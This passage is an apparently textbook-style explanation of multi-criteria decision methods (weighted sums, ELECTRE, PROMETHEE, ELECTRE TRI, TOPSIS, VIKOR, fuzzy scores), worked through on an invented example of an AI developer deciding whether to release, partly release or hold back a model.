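In theory, if the value function is linear, doubling a criterion's range should double its weight relative to the others. In experiments, people adjust their weights far less. The abstract of *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that people adjusted too little with both methods tested. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compiles results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The average for von Nitzsch and Weber's study was 0.34.

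Fischer's experiments, published as *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), show that the way people are asked for weights affects how much those weights respond to an attribute's range. According to Baron, people weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation, from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. When they rated importance directly, doubling the vacation range did not raise its weight. Monat gives a range sensitivity index of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for explicit trade-offs.

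People are similarly insensitive to the size of a risk. Baron describes a study in which Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. Respondents offered only 20% more for a device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4.

This bias could change a release decision. If a new model's misuse risk differs from the old one's by the same factor under full and limited release, the misuse scores on the local scale remain 0, 70 and 100, so only the weight can reflect the change. The table below assumes that the other three ratings stay the same and that people make 62% of the necessary adjustment, in line with Fischer's figure for swing weighting.

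| Misuse risk of the new model | Correct misuse rating | Best option | Rating after 62% of the adjustment | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 33 | Full release | 46 | Limited release |
| Unchanged | 67 | Limited release | 67 | Limited release |
| Three times as high | 200 | Hold | 149 | Limited release |

With incomplete adjustment, the developer chooses limited release all three times, including for a model that its own values say it should hold back.

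Monat's remedy combines fixed scales with ordinary importance ratings. He had 42 students and staff choose between three cars with nearly equal prices. All of them ranked the cars as he expected with this method, but six reversed the two weaker cars when they used swing weighting and local scales. However, Monat designed the test around a case where local scales do badly. His participants also set the worst price on their scales anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000, and an importance rating that ignores this difference has the same flaw as before. Fixed scales help because a tripled risk then shows up in the scores, but the weights should still come from swings.

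Baron describes another approach, in which people name two changes they consider equally large. A developer's executives could be asked what rise in the yearly chance of a serious incident would just cancel out a stated benefit. Asking before listing the options would be wise, because the list can influence the answer. In an experiment in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022), the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

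### Varying the benefit weight

Since no method yields exact weights, the analyst should check how far they can move before the decision changes. Let w be the weight on benefit, and let the other three share the remaining 1 − w in their original proportions of 30 to 15 to 10. The totals are then

- full release: 100w + 9.1(1 − w)
- limited release: 40w + 72.7(1 − w)
- hold: 81.8(1 − w)

The number in front of each bracket is the option's average score on the other three criteria. Hold and limited release tie when 40w = 9.1(1 − w), at a weight of about 0.19. Limited and full release tie when 60w = 63.6(1 − w), at about 0.51.

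| Benefit weight | Full release | Limited release | Hold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 69 | 74 | Hold |
| 0.30 | 36 | 63 | 57 | Limited release |
| 0.45 | 50 | 58 | 45 | Limited release |
| 0.60 | 64 | 53 | 33 | Full release |

The original weight of 0.45 is far from the point where hold wins but close to the point where full release wins. Full release wins if the benefit swing is worth about 1.9 times the misuse swing instead of 1.5 times. People judge such ratios poorly, so the case for limited over full release is weak, though the case against hold is fairly strong. The narrow margin between limited and full release also makes it easy to choose a weight for the result it produces.

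Scores need the same check. Anyone who agrees with Patel that public use teaches a developer more might raise full release's evidence score from 50 to 100. Its total would rise to 55, still below 58, but it would now win at a benefit weight of 0.48. An example in the British guidance on economic cases inadvertently shows how much one score can matter. A small change in weights moves option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5, but C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next. If C's score were 40, A would win under both sets of weights.

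### Whether usefulness can offset a catastrophe

Varying the weights does not address the objection that some harms should not be for sale at any price. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one criterion outweighs any finite loss on another.
2. Some harms, such as a pandemic that kills millions, are so bad that no amount of usefulness makes up for them.
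3. Releasing a model can cause such a harm.
4. A weighted sum can therefore approve a release that nobody should approve.

Premise 1 depends on the benefit scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot call the assumption behind it "Archimedean", meaning that steps of equal value, however small, eventually add up to more than any given difference. This holds if benefit has no upper limit, but in the invented table benefit stops at 100 and contributes at most 45 points to the total.

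Premise 2 is convincing if usefulness means faster office work. It is less convincing if the model would also speed up vaccines and prevent deaths of the same kind. Someone who still insists on Premise 2 in that case has lexicographic preferences, comparing options on safety first and considering benefit only to break a tie. They would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

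The problem with premise 3 is that it replaces a catastrophe with a chance of one. Almost any release carries some chance of catastrophe, and so does publishing a biology textbook. If no benefit could justify any such chance, nobody could release anything.

Yet putting a price on small chances can also produce disturbing results. At GovAI's rate of roughly $8 million per death, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing ten million people costs about $80 million a year, which equals the value of the time saved by the 10,000 security engineers in the earlier example. Readers who would accept this exchange have little reason to object to compensation. Otherwise, they need to say what chance would be low enough.

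One reply keeps the weighted sum but uses a steep value function, so that the safety score falls far below zero as the danger grows. A release that scores −150 for misuse has a total 45 points lower than one that scores 0, and 45 points is the most that benefits can add. Benefits beyond the top of their scale therefore add nothing, even if they are lives saved. Without that upper limit, a large enough benefit would again outweigh the danger. The result also depends heavily on estimates of rare disasters, for which evidence is thinnest.

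Another reply is to multiply instead of adding. The analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a zero on any criterion makes the total zero. In the release example, limited release gets 55, full release gets 0 because it is the least safe option, and hold gets 0 because it is the least useful. This rule therefore makes uselessness as disqualifying as danger. The zeros also result from the local scale. When all scores are above zero, a high score on one criterion can again compensate for a low score on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that a sum and a product can represent the same ranking. Taking logarithms converts this product into a weighted sum with steep value functions.

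Analysts can also eliminate unacceptable options before adding up the scores. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and removing the options that fall short. With the earlier minimum of 50 on both safety criteria, limited release then beats hold by 58 to 45 on the weighted sum. Outranking methods use vetoes to build a similar restriction into the comparison itself.

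Limits make decisions less consistent near the boundary, because a small difference in one score can rule out an option. If the minimum for safety from misaligned behaviour were 65, limited release would fail with its score of 60 and hold would win, even though the missing five points are worth only 0.75 points in the total and limited release leads hold by 13. Setting the limit also involves a trade-off, as with any fixed standard.

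Limits still seem the best of the three replies for catastrophic harms. Executives can openly debate a maximum chance of disaster, whereas the same judgement is hard to see in the curve of a value function. They can then use weights to compare the options that pass, where it is more reasonable to ask how much of one good they would give up for another.

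## Outranking, vetoes and sorting against fixed standards

In a weighted-sum analysis, a limit that removes unacceptable options is applied as a separate first step. Outranking methods combine the limit and the comparison in one procedure. Instead of calculating a total score for each option, the analyst compares options two at a time and checks whether one is better than the other on enough criteria.

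### Why Roy's group left the weighted sum

In 1965 the consultancy SEMA was using a method called MARSAN, which included a weighted sum, to help firms decide which new activities to take up. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and colleagues, 2005) reports that SEMA's engineers noticed serious drawbacks and consulted Bernard Roy, who devised a replacement the same year. He named it ELECTRE, from the French for "elimination and choice expressing the reality", and it became widely known after he published it in 1968.

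One drawback of the weighted sum is that it lets small leads on several criteria compensate for a large deficit on another. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in a later paper also called *Electre Methods*, compare two options on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first wins by 8.125 to 8.100 despite its much lower fourth score. The result is also fragile, since raising the second option's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order, and few tests could detect so small a difference.

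Roy also objected that a weighted sum always ranks one option above the other unless their totals are exactly equal. In *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* (1991), he argued that real decision-makers often hesitate because their values conflict, the data are imprecise, or "the decision-maker" is a loosely defined group. Exchange rates between criteria can also be unsettled. In a study of a highway route in the Paris region, stakeholders disagreed so strongly about these rates that the analysts could fix only a minimum and a maximum for each.

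### Concordance, cutoff and veto

An option a outranks an option b if there are good enough grounds for saying that a is at least as good as b. The simplest version, ELECTRE I with vetoes, has two conditions:

1. The concordance c(a, b), which is the total weight of the criteria on which a scores at least as high as b, reaches a cutoff s.
2. On no criterion does a fall so far short of b that the shortfall triggers a veto.

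Suppose the developer in the invented release example sets the cutoff at 0.55 and lets a shortfall of 50 points or more on either safety criterion trigger a veto. The other two criteria have no veto. The three options give six claims to check.

| Claim: at least as good as | Criteria in support | Concordance | Veto | Outranks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release, compared with full | Misuse, misaligned behaviour, evidence | 0.55 | No | Yes |
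| Full release, compared with limited | Benefit | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Limited release, compared with hold | Benefit, evidence | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Hold, compared with limited | Misuse, misaligned behaviour | 0.45 | No | No |
| Full release, compared with hold | Benefit, evidence | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Hold, compared with full | Misuse, misaligned behaviour | 0.45 | No | No |

Limited release outranks both full release and hold. It is less safe than hold, but its shortfalls of 30 and 40 points are too small for a veto. Full release and hold are incomparable because neither outranks the other. Full release has enough support among the criteria to outrank hold, but it falls 100 points short on both kinds of safety, which triggers a veto. Hold has too little support to outrank full release.

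The next step in ELECTRE I is to find the kernel, a set of options in which none outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by at least one inside it. Here the kernel contains only limited release, so the method recommends that option. In larger problems there can be cycles, in which a outranks b, b outranks c and c outranks a, as can also happen with majority voting. ELECTRE I treats the options in a cycle as equally good, which Figueira and his co-authors concede is open to criticism.

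The result in this example depends heavily on the cutoff. Every pair of options splits the weights 0.55 to 0.45, so at a cutoff of 0.60 no option outranks another and the kernel contains all three. Roy thought cutoffs between 0.60 and 0.80 were natural in practice, so the 0.55 that produces a clear winner is below his usual range. At a cutoff of 1, one option outranks another only if it is at least as good on every criterion, which is essentially the earlier check for dominated options.

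### Weights as votes

In ELECTRE a weight is a number of votes, not an exchange rate. The better option on a criterion gets all of that criterion's votes whether it leads by 1 point or 100, so the weights don't depend on the scale's range. In the weighted sum, redefining 100 on the benefit scale as twice the benefit of full release put hold ahead of full release unless the analyst adjusted the weights. In ELECTRE the same change affects nothing in the table above. Only a veto threshold on benefit, if there were one, would need rescaling.

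It also follows that the weights from swing weighting should be used here only as an illustration. Executives who value one swing 1.5 times as much as another have not said how many votes each criterion should have. Ersek Uyanık notes that the same weights mean different things in different models, and gives this as a reason not to ask people for weights directly.

The exact weights often have no effect. As Bouyssou points out in *Outranking Methods*, the result depends only on which groups of criteria reach the cutoff. At 0.55, benefit reaches it together with any other criterion, and so do the other three criteria together. Giving benefit two votes and each of the others one, with three votes needed to win, produces the same rule. Misuse has twice the weight of misaligned behaviour, but the two count equally under this rule.

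Evidence has the smallest weight, but it determines which option has the majority of the weight in all three comparisons because benefit and safety have 0.45 each. Figueira and his co-authors say that ELECTRE suits problems with more than five criteria, up to twelve or thirteen. This example suggests why, since with four criteria a minor one can decide every comparison. If full release scored 100 for evidence, following Patel's argument about public use, it would tie with limited release on that criterion. Each would then have a concordance of 0.55 against the other, and only the veto would keep full release from ranking equal with limited release.

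Roy preferred to find a range of weights that the people involved could accept and test whether the conclusion held throughout it, because he did not think weights had true values for an analyst to estimate. Bouyssou describes how to set both weights and veto thresholds by asking about imaginary options. To find a veto threshold for misuse, the analyst could describe a release that is better than hold on every other criterion but scores 0 for safety from misuse, and ask the executives whether it is at least as good as hold. If they say yes, misuse needs no veto; otherwise, the analyst raises that score until they agree. If they first agree at a score of 51, the remaining shortfall is 49, and a threshold of 50 fits their answer.

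### Small differences

A rule that counts a 1-point lead as a full vote is badly suited to noisy tests. Later versions of ELECTRE therefore give each criterion two more thresholds. Up to the indifference threshold q, a shortfall is too small to matter and the criterion still supports the claim fully. Beyond the preference threshold p, it gives no support. In between, the support falls in a straight line:

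share of the vote = (p − shortfall) / (p − q)

Suppose the misuse tests are rough and the analyst sets q at 20 and p at 40. Limited release falls 30 points short of hold on misuse, so it now gets half of that criterion's 0.30 weight. Its concordance against hold rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and it outranks hold even at a cutoff of 0.60. It still doesn't outrank full release at that cutoff.

The thresholds also change the result in the example from the 2010 paper. With q at 1 and p at 2, the first option's support stays at 0.75, while the second option's rises to 0.90. The paper prints 0.80, but its own terms add up to 0.90. With a veto threshold of 3, the first option's deficit of 3.1 points on the last criterion stops it from outranking the second. The second option therefore wins, whether its third score is 7.3 or 7.5.

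Choosing q and p takes judgement, but Roy argued that leaving them out amounts to setting them at zero, which is usually more arbitrary than a rough estimate. An AI developer could estimate q from repeated runs of the same test, since two options whose scores differ by no more than the spread between runs are practically tied.

### Is incomparability an answer?

Calling full release and hold "incomparable" is different from calling them tied, although a developer who wanted a decision may well feel that the analyst has dodged the question. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the matter, and until then a coin toss would do. But raising full release's evidence score from 50 to 60 would not make it outrank hold, because the vetoes remain, and few executives would want to toss a coin between releasing a dangerous model to everyone and releasing it to nobody.

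The weighted sum ranks full release above hold, but only because of 5 points for evidence, a criterion whose scores are debatable. Reporting full release as the better of the two would be misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct. It seems more honest to call them incomparable, and doing so doesn't affect the choice, because limited release outranks both.

At a cutoff of 0.60 the case is weaker. All three options are incomparable, including limited release and hold, which are 13 points apart in the weighted sum. Those two are incomparable only because the developer required slightly more than the 0.55 available, not because of a veto or a lack of evidence, and nobody could defend 0.60 over 0.55 as the right number. An analyst who reported only the result at 0.60 would be hiding that a small change in the cutoff produces a winner. Roy advised trying different combinations of thresholds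 and weights and reporting which conclusions stay the same.

Even when two options are incomparable for good reason, the developer still has to do something. Failing to decide means holding the model if it stays in storage until somebody reaches a decision, and releasing it if marketing has already set a launch date. An unresolved comparison therefore gives power to whoever controls the default. A developer can guard against this by agreeing beforehand what happens when options are incomparable, and by recording why they are. More testing can resolve a hesitation that comes from poor data, but it won't remove a conflict between usefulness and safety, which somebody with authority has to settle.

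Critics have also complained that outranking lacks theoretical foundations. Bouyssou concedes that Roy's proposal of ELECTRE I was more or less ad hoc. Researchers have since worked out axioms for such methods and linked the missing and circular comparisons to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. These results explain why ELECTRE sometimes doesn't produce an order, but they don't help a developer who needs one.

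### PROMETHEE's preference functions and flows

PROMETHEE is an outranking method that can always produce a complete ranking. *How to select and how to rank projects* (Brans, Vincke and Mareschal, 1986) kept the comparison of pairs but also took into account how far one option leads the other. For each criterion, the analyst picks one of the paper's six preference functions, which converts the size of the lead into a strength of preference between 0 and 1.

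| Function | Strength of preference for a lead of d |
|---|---|
| Usual | 1 for any lead |
| Quasi-criterion | 0 up to q, then 1 |
| Linear | d/p up to p, then 1 |
| Level | 0 up to q, ½ up to p, then 1 |
| Linear with indifference | 0 up to q, then rising steadily to 1 at p |
| Gaussian | 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), a smooth curve |

The preference index π(a, b) is the weighted average of these strengths over all criteria. An option's leaving flow is its average index against the other options, and its entering flow is their average index against it. The net flow is the first minus the second:

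φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a)

With the usual function, each lead counts in full, so the indices for the release example are the same 0.55 and 0.45 values as before. Limited release has a leaving flow of 0.55 and an entering flow of 0.45, which gives a net flow of +0.10. Full release has leaving and entering flows of 0.50, so its net flow is 0. Hold has a net flow of −0.10.

PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow. PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if it is no worse on either the leaving or the entering flow. If each option is better on one flow, the two are left incomparable. In Brans and colleagues' example of six hydroelectric projects, the first would produce 90 megawatts and require the evacuation of eight villages, while the second would produce 58 megawatts and require the evacuation of one. The second project has the higher leaving flow, 0.40 against 0.22, but also a slightly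 higher entering flow, 0.38 against 0.37, which counts against it. The two are therefore incomparable under PROMETHEE I. PROMETHEE II puts the second well ahead, and a reader who saw only that ranking would not know that the evidence was mixed. Brans and colleagues accept that a complete ranking is easier to use but consider the partial one more realistic.

In the release example, both versions rank limited release first, then full release, then hold. Full release now ranks above hold, which ELECTRE did not allow. PROMETHEE has no veto, so extreme danger on one criterion can lower an option's score by no more than that criterion's weight. A developer who wants some dangers to disqualify an option must screen the options before ranking them.

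The choice of function determines how compensatory the method is. Mareschal's *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* (2015) shows that with the usual function, PROMETHEE II is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. With a linear function whose threshold p is the same on every criterion and at least as large as the range of each scale, PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as the weighted sum. The table below shows both extremes and one case between them.

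| Preference function on every criterion | Limited release | Full release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Linear, p = 50 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Linear, p = 100 | +0.105 | −0.015 | −0.09 |

The order is the same in all three rows, which is mildly reassuring. In other problems the order may differ between rows, and an analyst could then choose between a vote and a weighted sum while appearing only to adjust a technical setting.

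Brans and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the thresholds. In 21 problems, they randomly varied the thresholds by up to 20%. The average rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98 for PROMETHEE and between 0.94 and 0.95 for ELECTRE III, a version of ELECTRE designed for ranking. However, the inventors of PROMETHEE ran this comparison, and stability is only part of what a user needs, since a rule that always recommended release would also be stable.

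### Sorting with ELECTRE TRI

All the methods so far compare options with one another. In *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) point out that the best option on a list may still not be desirable, which is a reason to compare options with norms instead. For example, a bank should not lend to the best of ten bad applicants. Roy's group developed an early sorting method for a large bank that had to accept or refuse firms' credit requests, and ELECTRE TRI is its more general successor.

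ELECTRE TRI uses the same outranking test but replaces the second option with a reference profile, the set of scores that marks the boundary between two classes. An option is acceptable if it outranks the profile. Sorting needs fixed scales, so all scores from here on are positions on such scales. Suppose the developer sets the profile at 30 for benefit to users, 50 for safety from misuse, 40 for safety from misaligned behaviour and 40 for evidence from monitored use, and keeps the cutoff of 0.55 and the two vetoes.

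| Option | Standards met | Concordance | Veto | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | All four | 1.00 | No | Acceptable |
| Full release | Benefit, evidence | 0.55 | Misuse | Unacceptable |
| Hold | Misuse, misaligned behaviour | 0.45 | No | Unacceptable |

Full release has enough support to pass, and only the veto on misuse stops it. Its shortfall on misuse is exactly 50, which triggers the veto because the rule reads "50 or more". Under Roy's definition, a shortfall must exceed the threshold to trigger a veto, so full release would have passed. This difference in wording changes the class of the most consequential option in the table, so anyone who writes such a rule should check the boundary cases first.

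This version of ELECTRE TRI is the pessimistic one. In the optimistic version, an option is unacceptable only if the profile outranks it and it does not outrank the profile. The two versions differ when an option and the profile are incomparable, as is the case for full release and hold. The profile is better than full release only on the two safety criteria, which give it a concordance of 0.45. Its concordance against hold is 0.55, but it scores 50 and 60 points lower on safety, which triggers the vetoes. All three options therefore pass under the optimistic rule, and only limited release passes under the pessimistic one. The pessimistic rule is the better choice for a release because it requires evidence that an option that could do harm meets the standard.

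Analysts can also use more than two classes. The 2010 paper suggests four, for actions that are "not advised", that need significant modifications, that need slight modifications, and that the analyst can advise without reservation. This suits AI developers, who can often add safeguards and test again. With a second, lower profile of 20, 30, 20 and 20, full release would have a concordance of 0.55 and no veto, since its shortfall on misuse would be only 30. It would be assigned to a middle class, "release only after changes", which is more useful to the engineers than a rejection.

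### The rule that every standard must be met

A simpler rule accepts an option only if it meets every standard. It needs no weights, cutoff or vetoes, and anyone can check the result. For the profile above, this rule gives the same classes as the pessimistic version of ELECTRE TRI. Limited release passes, full release fails on both kinds of safety, and hold fails on benefit and evidence.

The two rules give different results for other options. A limited release that scored 35 for evidence instead of 100 would miss only the evidence standard, by 5 points. The all-standards rule would reject it, while ELECTRE TRI would accept it with a concordance of 0.90. This leniency is the main appeal of ELECTRE TRI.

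In *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020) proved that a version of ELECTRE TRI with several profiles for the same boundary always gives the same classes as a set of checklists, where an option passes if it meets every standard on at least one checklist. In their example, a sorting model with three criteria and two profiles becomes 12 checklists, or 192 when the scales are finer. The developer's rule has one profile and is equivalent to only four checklists when scores are in whole points.

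| Checklist | Benefit | Safety from misuse | Safety from misaligned behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | Any | Any |
| B | 30 | 1 | 40 | Any |
| C | 30 | 1 | Any | 40 |
| D | Any | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Checklist C might alarm executives who had agreed to a profile of 30, 50, 40 and 40. It accepts a release that scores 1 for safety from misuse and 0 for safety from misaligned behaviour, if the release is moderately useful and the developer can monitor it in use. The veto on misaligned behaviour can never apply, because a score can't fall 50 points below a standard of 40. Checklist D accepts a release that benefits nobody. None of this is visible in the weights or thresholds, so a developer who uses ELECTRE TRI should write out the checklists before adopting the rule.

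The all-standards rule errs in the opposite direction, because each added standard makes it more likely to reject a good option. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe release, the rule would reject that release about 40% of the time. Developers would then have a reason to run fewer tests or set lower standards, neither of which makes the release safer.

A mixed rule would treat any shortfall on a safety standard as a veto. An option would then have to score at least 50 for misuse and 40 for misaligned behaviour, and meet the standard for either benefit or evidence. It could still pass after narrowly missing one of those two less critical standards, but benefits to users couldn't make up for a shortfall on safety. For severe harms, this seems better than either the developer's original rule or a rule that requires every standard to be met.

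### Is go or no-go a sorting problem?

Bouyssou and Marchant argue for sorting on the grounds that the best option may still be undesirable. This argument is weaker for releases than for loans, because a list of release options normally includes holding the model back, so the best option can be not to release. A stronger reason for sorting is that an option's class doesn't depend on the other options. The developer can therefore use the same standard for the next model, and an outside tester can check whether a release meets it without reconstructing the company's view of every alternative. Written release policies that attach safeguards to levels of dangerous capability have a similar structure.

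Someone still has to set the profile, because measurement can't establish that the right standard for misuse is 50. Ersek Uyanık proposes asking decision-makers to judge cases rather than choose parameters. The analyst describes a release and asks whether it is acceptable, with the other scores fixed so that the answer depends only on misuse. If a score of 50 is acceptable, the analyst next asks about 25, and keeps halving the interval. Seven questions locate a standard to within a point on a scale of 0 to 100. More questions of the same kind show which groups of criteria are sufficient. Four criteria form 16 possible groups, but many answers follow from others, because adding a criterion to a sufficient group can't make it insufficient.

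This procedure makes the standard easier to explain, but the standard can still be wrong, since the executives who answer the questions may want to launch the model. Ersek Uyanık also admits that the number and difficulty of the questions are the main obstacle in practice. People find it hard to judge an imaginary model with a misuse score of 37, and their answers near the boundary will be the least reliable.

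A single profile may also be too rigid. Executives might accept slightly weaker protection against misuse for a model that does exceptional good in medicine. Using the version with several profiles, the developer could add a second profile of 80, 40, 40 and 40, which lowers the misuse standard by 10 points for models with a much higher benefit. This allows compensation again, but as an explicit exception that other people can read and dispute.

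Like the minimum scores discussed earlier, a profile treats near misses sharply. Under the developer's rule, full release fails with a misuse score of 0 and passes with a score of 1. No executive would think one point that important, and no test could measure it. The usual version of ELECTRE TRI reduces the problem by making the veto gradual. For each criterion, a discordance d rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. When d is greater than the concordance c on one or more criteria, the analyst multiplies c by this factor for each of them:

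(1 − d) / (1 − c)

The result, called credibility, must reach the cutoff. Suppose the preference threshold on both safety criteria is 10 and the veto threshold is 50. Full release with a misuse score of 1 has a discordance of 0.975 on misuse and 0.75 on misaligned behaviour, so its credibility is only about 0.02 and it now fails clearly. It would pass only with scores of at least 18 for misuse and 8 for misaligned behaviour, and near those scores a single point could again change the result. The gradual veto moves the sharp boundary to a more sensible place but doesn't remove it. Adding a middle class such as "release only after changes" helps more, because an error near a boundary then leads to extra work instead of a launch.

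Holding the model back is harder to fit into the scheme. In the example, holding also fails the standard, because it offers no benefit and no evidence. A developer whose release options all fail will still hold the model, because holding is the default and never has to pass. In the earlier example of 10,000 security engineers, however, each year of delay would cost $80 million in lost time. A standard that covered only safety, as a rule for releases easily might, would leave these costs out.

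Treating the two unequally is defensible because a developer can release a stored model later but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument is weaker if the developer releases the model through its own servers, which it can shut down, and weaker still if delay does serious harm, for example by leaving defenders without a tool that attackers already have. In that case every option might fail its standard, and sorting gives no way to choose the least bad. The developer would have to compare the failures and explain why it accepts one of them.

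## Distance-based and fuzzy ranking

Unlike sorting, distance-based methods always give a ranking, because they measure how close each option comes to an imaginary perfect one. Experts often know a score only roughly or can express it only in words, and fuzzy methods account for this. Researchers often combine the two kinds of method, including in studies that rank AI systems.

### TOPSIS step by step

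Hwang and Yoon introduced TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to an ideal solution", in 1981. It ranks options by how close they are to an ideal point and how far they are from an anti-ideal one.

1. The analyst puts all scores on a common scale. Here it is enough to divide them by 100.
2. The analyst multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion.
3. The ideal point combines the best weighted score on every criterion, and the anti-ideal point combines the worst. Here these are (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10) and (0, 0, 0, 0).
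4. For each option, the analyst measures the straight-line distance to the ideal point, D⁺, and to the anti-ideal point, D⁻, by squaring the gap on each criterion, adding the squares and taking the square root.
5. The closeness of the option is D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), which runs from 0 at the anti-ideal point to 1 at the ideal point.

For example, full release has no gap to the ideal on benefit and gaps of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on the other criteria, so D⁺ is √(0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025), or 0.339.

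| Option | Distance to ideal | Distance to anti-ideal | Closeness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.339 | 0.453 | 0.57 | 50 |
| Limited release | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.51 | 58 |
| Hold | 0.461 | 0.335 | 0.42 | 45 |

TOPSIS ranks full release first, although limited release is closer to the ideal. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004) show in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* that this can happen because the formula adds the distances from the ideal and anti-ideal points without considering which matters more. In their view, people naturally aim for the ideal, and distance from the anti-ideal point (D⁻) matters only in particular situations. D⁻ does not measure caution, though a cautious developer might consider releasing a dangerous model one of those situations. Full release is farthest from the anti-ideal point because it is so useful, even though it has the worst possible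 score on both kinds of safety.

### Why squaring favours full release

TOPSIS multiplies each gap by its weight before squaring, so it squares the weights too. This raises benefit's share of the total weight from 45% to 62% and lowers the combined share of the two safety criteria from 45% to 35%. If the analyst instead squares the unweighted gaps and then multiplies them by the ordinary weights, limited release ranks first with a closeness of 0.57, against 0.50 for full release.

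The result therefore depends on how many columns the table uses for each concern. Suppose the developer merges the two safety columns into one with a weight of 0.45, and gives each option the weighted average of its two safety scores. The weighted sum doesn't change, but under TOPSIS limited release now beats full release by 0.54 to 0.50. Developers usually have many safety tests and few measures of benefit, so a TOPSIS table with one column per test would reduce safety's influence on the ranking, even if nobody had decided that safety matters less.

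Another problem is that the order can depend on where a scale starts, because standard TOPSIS divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its column. This scaling leaves the order in the release example unchanged, with closeness values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.39. Opricovic and Tzeng illustrate the problem with a novice climber choosing between three mountains on risk and altitude. With risk on a scale of 1 to 5 and altitude in metres above sea level, TOPSIS ranks the lowest and safest mountain first. If the risk scale runs from 6 to 10 instead and altitude is in kilometres above the foothills, that mountain comes last and the middle one comes first.

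An AI developer could run into this when choosing a baseline for risk. In the earlier example of epidemic risk, the baseline didn't affect the choice between options when risk was scored on a linear scale. But standard TOPSIS scaling makes the gap between the best and worst options about 40% larger for added risk than for total risk, which has the same effect as raising the weight on risk. Scaling each criterion linearly between its best and worst values removes this problem. TOPSIS then picks the middle mountain in both versions of the climber's problem.

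### VIKOR and the largest shortfall

VIKOR, which Opricovic developed, uses only distance from the ideal but measures it in two ways. S is the sum of an option's weighted shortfalls from the best score on each criterion, and R is the largest of those shortfalls. Opricovic and Tzeng describe a low S as good for the majority and a low R as limiting the regret of an opponent. The analyst rescales each measure so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and then combines them:

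Q = v × rescaled S + (1 − v) × rescaled R

The option with the lowest Q comes first. The table uses the usual value of v, 0.5.

| Option | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Full release | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hold | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

VIKOR recommends a single option only if that option is best on S or R and leads in Q by at least 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options. With three options, the required lead is 0.5. Limited release is best on both S and R but leads by only 0.39, so VIKOR proposes limited and full release together as compromise solutions. This is reasonable because a small change in the benefit weight puts full release ahead in the weighted sum.

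R protects against disaster less than it seems to. Hold has the largest R because it loses all the benefit, which has a weight of 0.45, while full release fails completely on misuse, which has a weight of only 0.30. A shortfall never disqualifies an option the way a veto does in ELECTRE, even though Opricovic and Tzeng describe decision-making with v below 0.5 as "with veto".

### Fuzzy numbers and defuzzification

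Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. Membership in a fuzzy set can take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1 as in an ordinary set. A safeguard might belong to the set of "strong" safeguards to degree 0.7. A triangular fuzzy number applies this idea to a score, using a lowest value l, a most plausible value m and a highest value u. Membership rises linearly from 0 at l to 1 at m, then falls linearly to 0 at u.

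If the testers give limited release a misuse score of (40, 70, 85) instead of 70, a score of 55 has a membership of 0.5. This means that 55 is halfway to fully plausible, not that it has a 50% chance of being right.

To add two triangular numbers, the analyst adds their lowest, middle and highest values separately. To multiply one by an ordinary weight, the analyst multiplies all three values. Limited release gets 37 points from the other three criteria, so its total is

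37 + 0.30 × (40, 70, 85) = (49, 58, 62.5)

Defuzzification turns such a result into a single number so that the options can be ranked. The most common method is the centroid, (l + m + u)/3, which gives 56.5 here. Full release still scores 50, so limited release ranks higher.

The centroid does not show that limited release could score as low as 49 and lose to full release. If its misuse score were (60, 65, 70), its total would be (55, 56.5, 58). The centroid would still be 56.5, but limited release could not fall below full release. A developer who saw only the two options' centroids would have no more reason to test further in the first case than in the second.

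The overlap grows if full release's score for evidence is also uncertain. Suppose that score is (30, 50, 100), to allow for the argument that public use teaches a developer more. Full release's total then becomes (48, 50, 55), and the two triangles cross at a membership of 0.43. Fuzzy analysts call this value the degree of possibility that full release is at least as good as limited release.

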